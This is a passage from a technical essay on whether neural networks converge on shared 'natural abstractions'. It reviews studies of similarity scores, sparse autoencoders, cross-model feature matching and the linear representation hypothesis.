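Teleosemantics, an influential answer, holds that a state represents whatever evolution selected it to track. A standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. The copy's brain states have no evolutionary history and so, on this view, no meaning. AI systems have no evolutionary history either, but Nicholas Shea's version allows a state to acquire its function through learning, which would include states in networks. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should study what the rest of a network does with a representation, as well as compare activations.

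Supporters of natural abstraction can accept much of this. Their hypothesis is about which summaries learners keep for prediction, and it can be true whatever those summaries mean in Fodor's sense. Mistakes that lead to bad predictions increase a network's error during training, so shared mistakes should survive mainly where the training data contain no cases that reveal them. This argument is much stronger for dogs in ordinary photographs than for unfamiliar situations, where a shared mistake may never have affected training.

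*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects to the Platonic interpretation. The mathematics only relates observations to one another, and the endpoint in Huh and colleagues' argument is a statistic about which observations occur together, so it depends on the collection of observations. Suppose the two events in the earlier example, whose logarithm was 3.9, are a dog and a leash appearing in a photograph. In a collection from a place where most dogs run free, the two might appear together in only 0.1% of photographs instead of 0.5%, and the logarithm would be 2.3. Networks trained on the same collection can agree on this value even though it isn't a fact about dogs in general.

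This objection applies less to natural latents. The regions of a gas are independent given its temperature, however often an observer encounters hot gases, so mediation can hold in collections with very different frequencies. But similarity scores don't share this advantage, so it supports the convergence evidence only if the networks are agreeing on natural latents.

### From similar neighborhoods to natural latents

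In *Natural Latents*, a variable must make the parts of a system independent, and an observer must be able to recover it from each part separately. A similarity score tests neither condition, because it compares how two networks arrange their representations of whole inputs.

Suppose each input is a list of 100 fair coin tosses, and two networks store every toss in the same way. Their CKA and neighbor overlap are both 1. But the tosses are independent, so they share no information for a latent to capture, and the only natural latent is the empty one.

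Two networks can also have a low CKA when both contain the same natural latent in the same form. Suppose the tosses come from a coin with one of two biases, and there are enough of them to make the bias a natural latent. Each network stores the bias in one neuron and uses ten other neurons for details that the other network ignores. If all eleven activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA is 1/11, or about 0.09.

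Shi and colleagues found a related effect in small linear networks trained to compress and reconstruct data. With enough data, separately trained copies keep essentially the same information, up to a reversible mixing of their activations. But under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met a strict standard for CKA or for neighbors at any finite amount of data tested, because the random starting weights had a lasting effect on distances. With a penalty on large weights, the copies agreed reliably once they had enough data. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks have different abstractions.

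The pattern of scores for vision and language models is still suggestive. Suppose pictures fall into 100 equally common categories, and two networks both group pictures by category but arrange the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. In a collection of 1,000 pictures, each picture has nine others in its category, so the networks share about nine of its ten nearest neighbors. In a collection of a million, each picture has 9,999 others in its category, and the fraction of the ten nearest neighbors that the networks share falls to about 0.001. For the nearest 10,000, the fraction they share is almost 1.

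This is an exaggerated version of what Koepke and colleagues found, and we would expect something like it if natural abstractions are roughly discrete, as Wentworth claims. The fall in larger collections then counts against the platonic representation hypothesis but not against the natural abstraction hypothesis. This argument may make the natural abstraction hypothesis too easy to defend. One commenter complained that its supporters readily accept that many systems fail to converge on the same abstractions but don't treat this as evidence against it.

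To rule out that defense, researchers would have to name the shared categories and test them. The obvious candidates, ImageNet's classes, appear to fail mediation. If a class accounted for everything a picture and its caption have in common, the vision model's distances between pictures in that class would be unrelated to the language model's distances between their captions, but Koepke and colleagues found that they are correlated. A richer latent variable that also includes color, pose and setting might account for the rest. Nobody appears to have looked for one or measured how well it could be recovered from the picture alone and from the caption alone.

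## Whether different networks learn the same individual features

Before researchers can test a category that two networks supposedly share, they have to find it in each network. Similarity scores don't help them find it, because two networks can get a perfect score even when their neurons represent different properties. Suppose one network has a neuron for an animal's furriness F and another for its size S. A second network has one neuron for 0.6F + 0.8S and another for 0.8F − 0.6S. A dog with F = 3 and S = 4 produces the activations (3, 4) in the first network and (5, 0) in the second. The second network's activations are a mirror image of the first's, so the dot product between any two animals' activations is the same in both networks. CKA and neighbor overlap therefore both equal 1, even though the second network has no neuron for furriness or for size.

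This difference matters for Wentworth's claim that abstractions are roughly discrete, which rules out arbitrary mixtures of furriness and size.

### Early studies

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) distinguished between two possibilities: different networks might learn features that match one by one, or groups of features that cover the same low-dimensional space without matching individually. The paper introduced ways to pair neurons one to one, one to many and many to many.

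In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks form much the same features and connect them in much the same ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes strong universality from weak universality, in which networks share algorithms but encode them differently.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives a clear case of the weak version. In one of its tasks, addition modulo 113, the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. A network can do this by placing each number a on a circle, at k × a/113 of a full turn, for some whole number k. With k = 16, the number 5 goes to 80/113 of a turn and 9 goes to 144/113, the same place as 31/113. Adding the two turns gives 111/113, which is where 14 goes. Any k from 1 to 56 works equally well.

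Four networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, all solved the task almost perfectly. They relied on these values of k:

| Network | Values of k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only one value, 56, appears twice. If each network's values were random, we would expect about 1.3 matches among the six pairs of networks. So the networks learned the same kind of feature but not the same individual features.

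### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are poor units for comparing larger networks because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons.

Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the activations with its direction and replaces a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, as they should be. If the first two are present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features come out at half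 strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. The first neuron takes part in all three features, so someone who studied it alone would find no single meaning.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. In its basic form, it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the autoencoder's copy of x. Each number fᵢ is the strength of one dictionary entry. The loss penalizes errors in the copy, and it penalizes the total strength of the entries so that only a few are on at a time. λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Many recent versions drop the penalty on total strength and keep only the k strongest entries.

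Each dictionary entry has a row of W, the encoder, which determines when the entry is active, and a column of D, the decoder, which is the direction the entry adds to the copy. Researchers usually interpret an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. But the loss depends only on how accurate the copy is and how many entries it uses, so an entry is at best a candidate for a feature that the network uses.

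### Matching entries between language models

Researchers can't compare two networks' directions directly, so they give both networks the same text and see which entries activate on the same tokens. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each entry in one model with the entry in another whose activation correlated most strongly with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several entries had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

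They then tested whether the remaining features had the same relations to each other in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds weighted combinations of coordinates in one set of directions that correlate with combinations in the other. For middle layers of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. A stricter comparison, of the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

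They also compared groups of entries that respond to related words. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of layers from two Pythia models and one pair from two generations of Gemma.

| Group | Pythia, matched | Pythia, random | Gemma, matched | Gemma, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
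| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The score for countries in Gemma was not statistically significant.

These results show that some features have counterparts and that the counterparts have similar relations. They don't show that most features have counterparts, because the scores leave out about 80% of the pairs. A good match between individual entries also did not guarantee a good match between their relations. Some sets of pairs had an average correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

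As a control, Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia model with a copy whose weights were mostly random. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and those had very low scores. The drop from 20% to 1% overstates the effect of training the model, because the researchers had trained the dictionaries for this control themselves, on much less text. Even in other comparisons that used such dictionaries, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed.

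### One dictionary for several networks

Instead of matching separate dictionaries, researchers can train one dictionary on several networks. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained to classify images. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 entries. At every training step, the method picks a model at random and encodes its activations as a list of entry strengths z. All three decoders then try to reconstruct their own model's activations from z:

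loss = |x₁ − D₁z| + |x₂ − D₂z| + |x₃ − D₃z|

Entry 500, for instance, has a different direction in each model, but training pushes it to represent the same thing in all of them.

More than 1,000 entries came on about equally often in the three models, and another large group came on mainly in two of the three. An entry can come on equally often in each model but for different images, so the researchers also counted how often it came on in all three together. Roughly the 100 most important entries did so 50% to 80% of the time that they came on in any given model. Entries that contributed more to the reconstruction also tended to come on together more often. Some entries were specific to one model. For example, only DINOv2 had entries for lines that converge toward a vanishing point.

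Thasarathan and colleagues then trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model and looked for the shared entries in each one. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found 23% of the shared entries in SigLIP's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the classifier's, compared with 0% for random directions. They suggest that joint training can discover shared concepts that separate training misses. Joint training could also create some of the agreement, because its loss rewards entries that work for every model.

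Studies of crosscoders, a related kind of joint dictionary, support this concern. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard method overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to offset the same bias by reserving some dictionary entries for shared features, so the rest can more easily capture features unique to one model.

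In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a joint dictionary for four language models from different companies and institutes, each with roughly a billion parameters. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When each model chose its 128 strongest entries for a piece of text without seeing the others' choices, all four chose the same 59 on average. A typical entry's strengths correlated at about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times as high as for separate dictionaries that the researchers matched afterwards.

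The models were less similar in how strongly each entry affects their output. Scores for this effect had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Two models may therefore detect the same topic but use that information differently.

Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and added models that had not been used to create it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from Tencent, the frozen dictionary reconstructed activations as well as a dictionary of its own did. This is better evidence than the original four models provide, because Hunyuan had no influence on which entries the dictionary contained. But its encoder was still trained to select the same entries as the original models, so the result shows that Hunyuan's activations contain the shared features, not that a separate dictionary would have found them.

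*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method, translating each model's activations into a common space and then training one sparse autoencoder there. For the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active entries. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the autoencoder.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared features without using sparse autoencoders. It decomposed the representations of 162 vision models by writing the similarities between objects as a sum of a few nonnegative dimensions. Many dimensions recurred across models, and these predicted both brain activity in macaques and people's judgments of similarity better than model-specific dimensions did. One collection of models, each trained on a single visual task, shared fewer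 dimensions with the rest, especially when the task was geometric. The researchers call the convergence "far from complete". The influence of the task counts only weakly against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the single-task models were narrow learners.

### Two dictionaries for one network

All these comparisons assume that a sparse autoencoder reliably finds a network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, that differed only in their random starting weights.

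Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so their directions can be compared by cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold is high for a layer with 768 neurons, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

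Two dictionaries for one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 entries, shared 42% of their entries. Two for a layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 entries, shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries had clear meanings, so a single dictionary can miss features that people would recognize. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

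Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an entry reappeared on average in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the network and dictionary size were different and this study required only the decoder directions to match. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

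The result depends heavily on how the autoencoder limits the number of active entries:

| Method | Average entries on | Variance explained | Almost never reappear | Almost always reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Keep the 32 strongest | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| Keep the 64 strongest | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| Learned threshold for each entry | 93 | 90% | 4% | 60% |

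The unstable entries contributed little to the network's predictions. Removing them hurt the predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable entries, a ratio chosen to account for how rarely unstable entries activate. The unstable entries often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Their directions also lay in a smaller part of the activation space that was largely the same across dictionaries.

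Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data containing 100 known features. Eighty had directions spread through a 32-dimensional space, and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to choose directions within a plane.

When the GPT-2 experiment was repeated on a copy with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply. Automatically written explanations of the random network's entries could still score well. Stability is therefore a better test of whether an entry reflects something the network has learned than a plausible explanation is.

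Two sparse autoencoders can both reconstruct a network's activations well and still learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feature dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token dictionary but closely matched only 2% of its entries. A dictionary trained on 50 million tokens matched 29%. They prove that the dictionaries must eventually agree as the data grow, but only if training finds the best dictionary and there is only one best dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss features that researchers know are there.

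*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that an earlier method, archetypal sparse autoencoders, had seemed stable only because the dictionaries started from the same weights. The paper proposes a change in training that makes dictionaries agree more often.

### Dictionary size

Researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has, and that number affects what the entries represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 small.

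One test of completeness was to move entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that improves the copy adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse mostly repeats what was already there. Entries whose cosine similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the copy. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

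Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square by turning on "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for every combination, so only "blue square" has to turn on. The training method favors the larger dictionary because it needs fewer active entries, even though it contains no new information.

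Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split each direction into about four parts on average. A direction for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so most directions were not simply sums of a few others.

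Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of features can exist. They assume that every representation is a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, or dictionary, and that the inputs are varied enough. They prove that no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than K active entries. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active entries for some inputs.

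This theorem does not apply to the colored shapes because they are not varied enough. No shape is both blue and red, and "blue" and "square" always occur at the same strengths. If blueness and squareness varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce every mixture of them. Whether the theorem applies to a language model therefore depends on how freely its features combine.

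Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for the full list should still recover the features that are most common in its training data. They derived three predictions from this and tested them on two text-embedding models, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries:

- **Many entries should survive as the dictionary grows.** About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of about 4,000 had matches in all five larger ones.
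- **Dictionaries trained on different text should share entries.** Pairs trained on five kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- **Large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features.** For word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned.

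The return of broad features is the most informative result, because on the usual view they should keep splitting into narrower ones. The other two results test the theory less strictly, since it predicts that many entries will match but not how many. The theory also requires the right number of active entries, which may explain part of the difference from the GPT-2 results. All three tests compared dictionaries for the same network, so they are evidence that a single network has stable features, but not that different networks share them.

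### What the disagreements imply for discreteness

When two autoencoders trained on the same network produce different dictionaries, the disagreement isn't evidence against convergence between networks, because only one network is involved. One or both autoencoders may have been trained badly or on too little data, or their dictionaries may differ in size and so capture different levels of detail. None of these explanations would make the network's abstractions less discrete.

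A network with no preferred set of directions would be a bigger problem for discreteness. This may be true of the unstable entries in GPT-2. Another example is the months of the year, which GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all arrange in a circle. A dictionary has to cover the circle with separate directions, and several sets of directions may work about equally well. The networks could still share a discrete abstraction, but it would be the whole circle rather than any one direction.

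For most entries, the evidence better supports the view that features are discrete. Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities between entries in different dictionaries fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones. If possible features formed a continuum, we would expect many partial matches. The reappearance rates in GPT-2 also bunched near 0% and 100%, although the cutoff at 0.7 could have produced some of that bunching.

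Disagreement between networks is harder to measure because dictionaries fitted to the same network also disagree. If refitting a dictionary to the same network reproduces only 42% of its entries, a 40% match between two networks, measured the same way, would be close to full agreement. Researchers could reduce this problem by fitting several dictionaries to each network and comparing only the entries that keep reappearing.

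Even a real difference between networks need not count against discreteness. The networks that learned addition learned different values of k, but these all came from the same 56 options, and no network can use a value halfway between 16 and 17. Their differences are evidence against strong universality in a task with many equally good solutions. Only a smooth range of mixtures would count against discreteness, and a joint dictionary is poorly suited to finding such a range because it assigns every network's version of a feature to the same entry.

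## Whether linear features confirm abstraction theory

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of directions, so researchers who use one to find features assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions. People recognize many of the features they have found, which seems to support the natural abstraction hypothesis. The strength of that support depends on what theorists of abstraction had predicted and on whether other explanations imply the same features.

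### Word arithmetic and sparse coding

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that they could do arithmetic with the lists of numbers a language network used to represent words. Suppose "man" is (1, 2), "woman" is (1, 5) and "king" is (7, 2). Then king − man + woman = (7, 5), and the word closest to that point is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman", (0, 3), works as a direction for gender.

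The arithmetic was less reliable than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of word vectors that solved 75% of such puzzles on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The linear representation hypothesis took its current form in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wrote that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

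Sparse autoencoders have a different origin. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces them to a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field, neuroscientists studying how the visual cortex might describe an image using only a few active cells. Both ideas are older than Wentworth's work on abstraction.

The hypothesis has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak one, that some are. One clear counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its supporters can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features the hypothesis covers.

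### The case for confirmation

Wentworth made the basic argument in an early post, *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every particle in a forest would predict the forest accurately, but no single number in it would stand for "tree", and someone would still have to work out which particles belong to the trees. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept will be easy to find. But researchers had found networks, trained without labels, in which one neuron or one direction stood for "tree". They had seen this with various designs and datasets, so a quirk of one network could not explain it. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction.

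Later discoveries fit the same pattern. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The following year, Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. Strengthening that direction made the model write about the bridge. Other groups have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places.

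These descriptions can also be compact. Recording which 32 of 131,072 dictionary entries are active takes about 430 bits, and recording their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 512. The total is far less than the 65,536 bits that a layer of 4,096 activations can hold. A supporter can argue that the natural abstraction hypothesis implied compact, recognizable concepts, and that researchers then found thousands of them.

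### What the theory predicted

The explanation for "tree" came after the observation, so it can't count as a successful prediction. The theory deserves some credit for a broader expectation. In his 2021 plan, Wentworth proposed that many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the summaries people use, two years before Bricken and colleagues published their features. But he did not specify how many recognizable features a network should have, or how few would count against the theory.

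The theory gave no reason to expect directions in particular, because a latent's mediation and redundancy errors stay the same under any reversible recoding. For example, a network could store a latent with values from 0 to 6 as the number itself, its square, a point on a circle or an arbitrary seven-word code, and the errors would be identical. The mathematics of natural latents would have been equally compatible with finding every concept on a tangled curve.

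The theory did not predict sparsity either. Some of the sparsity comes from the method, because an autoencoder that keeps only the 32 strongest entries produces descriptions with 32 entries for any network.

### Rival explanations

Language models could have learned recognizable concepts from human text, which already divides the world into bridges, trees and capital cities. This problem of shared training data is worse for features than for similarity scores, because researchers select features partly by whether they can name them. *An ontology of representations* raises this concern about selection in image networks, where researchers tend to notice edge detectors and pay less attention to neurons like one that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Naming is also a weak test, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic explanations can score well even for a network with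 random weights.

Efficient coding could explain the simplest visual features. Edge detectors are roughly what an engineer would derive as a compact way to describe small patches of a photograph. *An ontology of representations* compares networks that share these detectors to calculators that give the same value of pi. Efficient coding is a much weaker explanation for features like "dog" or "tree", because nobody has derived a best detector for them.

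The way networks are built offers a simpler explanation for directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that networks consist largely of weighted sums, which can read or change a direction with little distortion. Many networks also rescale their activations at regular intervals, which preserves directions better than lengths. Other researchers have proved that the usual training objective encourages linear structure in a language model's final layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

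| Explanation | Implies recognizable concepts | Implies directions | Implies sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Yes | No | No |
| Learning from human text | Yes | No | No |
| Efficient coding | Simple ones, such as edges | No | Yes |
| Network design and training objective | No | Yes | No |

One experiment helps separate these explanations. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear formula could turn a model's activations for a subject into its activations for a related object, such as a country into its capital. This worked for pairs that often appear together in the training data but failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier researchers had found the same contrast between capitals and executives, even though the models were accurate on both kinds of fact.

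How often a fact appears in text depends mostly on what people write about, while mediation can hold at any frequency. Linear form therefore seems to follow frequency more than naturalness. The evidence is only correlational so far, and a relation between two words is not quite the same as a latent.

### Whether the features are natural latents

The most direct way to connect the features to the theory would be to measure how closely the features satisfy the two conditions in *Natural Latents*, for instance with the two halves of a text as the parts. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement.

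Many features would probably fail. For example, researchers have found a feature in a small language model that responds to words beginning with "w". The rest of a text usually reveals little about a particular word's first letter, so the feature is barely redundant. But if it is on for 1% of words, its entropy is only 0.081 bits, and its redundancy error can't be larger than that. An error of 0.081 bits would look excellent for most latents, but it is the largest error this feature can have. All rare features have this problem, so their errors have to be compared with their entropy.

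The Golden Gate Bridge feature should do better on redundancy, because each half of an article about the bridge will probably mention it. The feature can't do well on mediation by itself, because the two halves also share a language, a style and many other subjects. A latent can't account for more shared information than its own entropy. If two halves of a text share 50 bits and each feature has an entropy of 0.081 bits, full mediation requires more than 600 features. Researchers would therefore have to test large sets of features together, which brings back the difficulty of estimating mediation in high dimensions.

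### Wentworth's doubts about directions

Wentworth has not treated these discoveries as confirming his theory. In 2023 he argued that researchers who take neurons, parts of weight matrices or directions as the units of representation are choosing an ontology, a set of basic categories, when they should be discovering the one the network uses. He compared this to modeling a system as a decision tree and finding that the tree has to be enormous, which may only show that a tree was a poor choice. He considers neurons that respond to several unrelated things a sign of the same mistake.

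Linear probes can fail when researchers look for the categories people use rather than the ones the network uses. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello. Probes for whether each disc was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99% when the probes tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. No weighted sum of ownership and whose turn it is gives the color, because a disc is black if it is the mover's and black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and white is to move.

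Sparse autoencoders don't fully avoid this mistake. Suppose a network draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. An autoencoder with a large dictionary might still give "giraffe" and "elephant" an entry each, because its training favors activating one entry over fifty. People would recognize both entries, but the part of the network that does the drawing wouldn't use the concept of a giraffe.

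Wentworth was less negative when a reader asked him about sparse dictionaries in 2023. He had not studied them closely, but he thought the superposition research behind them had made some progress toward discovering the right categories, so the method might be basically right. He would want to know whether its design choices were arbitrary, and which human concepts are sparse features of the world in the exact sense the method requires.

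In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he doubted that sparse features covered all the patterns that matter, but he accepted that they are common in the environment. This gives abstraction theory the beginning of an explanation, which is that networks might have sparse features because the world does.

Measurements of what the autoencoders leave out support his doubt. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that when one layer's activations are replaced with the copy made by one of the best autoencoders of the time, a language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part could contain patterns of other kinds, or ordinary directions that the autoencoder failed to learn.

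Wentworth's remark in *The Plan − 2025 Update* about commutative diagrams, in which two routes of calculation must agree, is more favorable to sparse features. He did not derive why sparse activations are an approximate solution, but a simple case shows how the diagrams and sparsity could be connected. One route adds two lists of activations and then replaces negative numbers with zero, and the other replaces the negatives before adding. For 3 and −2, the first route gives 1 and the second gives 3. For (3, 0) and (0, −2), both give (3, 0). The routes agree wherever at least one list has a zero, so they agree almost everywhere if most activations are zero.

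A worked-out version could explain sparsity from a principle about how networks have to calculate, but it would still be explaining something researchers already knew.

### Circles, spirals and layers

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, so moving forward three days is the same rotation from any starting day. A line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday.

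No single direction can represent the circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 along the first axis and differ only along the second. Other groups found that models doing two-digit addition arrange numbers in a spiral. Csordás and colleagues found that a small recurrent network stored a token's sequence position in concentric layers, like an onion's.

These results refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but not the natural abstraction hypothesis. The circle may even support the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the week is a cycle. The interpretability company Goodfire similarly argues in *The world inside neural networks* that the geometry inside networks reflects structure in the world outside them. But if both straight directions and circles count as support, the shape of a feature doesn't test the theory. A participant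 in the discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* complained that the linear hypothesis was also hard to disprove, because researchers often left "feature" so vague.

### What counts as the same representation

In September 2026, Yao, Li and Liu argued in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is several claims under one name. "Linear" may describe a constant step between activations, as with "king" and "queen", or a weighted sum that reads a feature. It may also mean that activations are sums of feature directions, or that a feature occupies a flat subspace such as a plane. The weekday circle contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction but is compatible with the subspace claim, since a circle fits in a plane.

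Yao and colleagues hold that each of these claims is incomplete until one specifies the transformations that leave a representation essentially the same. Mathematicians call such a set of transformations a group, and its effect on the activations a group action. If the group contains every reversible linear change, straight lines stay straight, but angles and lengths are not meaningful. If it contains only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, angles are meaningful too. Lengths are meaningful only if scaling is also excluded.

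Researchers can't always choose the group freely, because the network's design may already allow some changes that leave its computation the same. A transformer decides how much one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of a query and a key, which are both lists of numbers. Multiplying the first number in every query by ten and dividing the first number in every key by ten leaves all the dot products unchanged. But two perpendicular query directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The angle between features in the queries is therefore not determined by what the network computes.

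The confusion can arise within a single study. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. In one experiment they added a vector in that direction to the model's activations, and the vector's length affected the result. In another they removed the direction from the activations, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both experiments worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that they are evidence about two different mathematical objects.

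One objection is that researchers study a particular trained network, and its angles and lengths are facts about that network even if other weights would do the same job. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that anyone who wants to generalize must show that the geometry recurs across training runs. This applies to abstraction theorists, because their hypothesis is about many learners. Their conditions for a natural latent also treat every reversible recoding of a latent as equivalent, including recodings that bend straight lines, so the conditions have no bearing on whether a feature is linear.

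### How much confirmation the features give

The recognizable features are some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a long search that found nothing familiar would have counted strongly against it. But rival explanations also make such features likely. Suppose someone thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis and the view that networks merely copy human categories are equally likely, and gives the features a 90% chance of appearing under the first and 80% under the second. Finding them should raise the probability of the first from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. These figures are guesses, but the increase will be small whenever the two chances are close.

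The linearity and sparsity of the features provide almost no further support for abstraction theory, since the theory implied neither. For stronger evidence, theorists would have to predict which features a network will have. For example, they could choose pairs of variables that appear equally often in the training data, where only one variable in each pair is close to being a natural latent, and predict that networks will represent that one more reliably.

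## Singular learning theory and its measurements on networks

Abstraction theory describes what a good summary of the world would contain, but not how training would put that summary into a network's weights. Singular learning theory starts from the weights. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function, as in neural networks.

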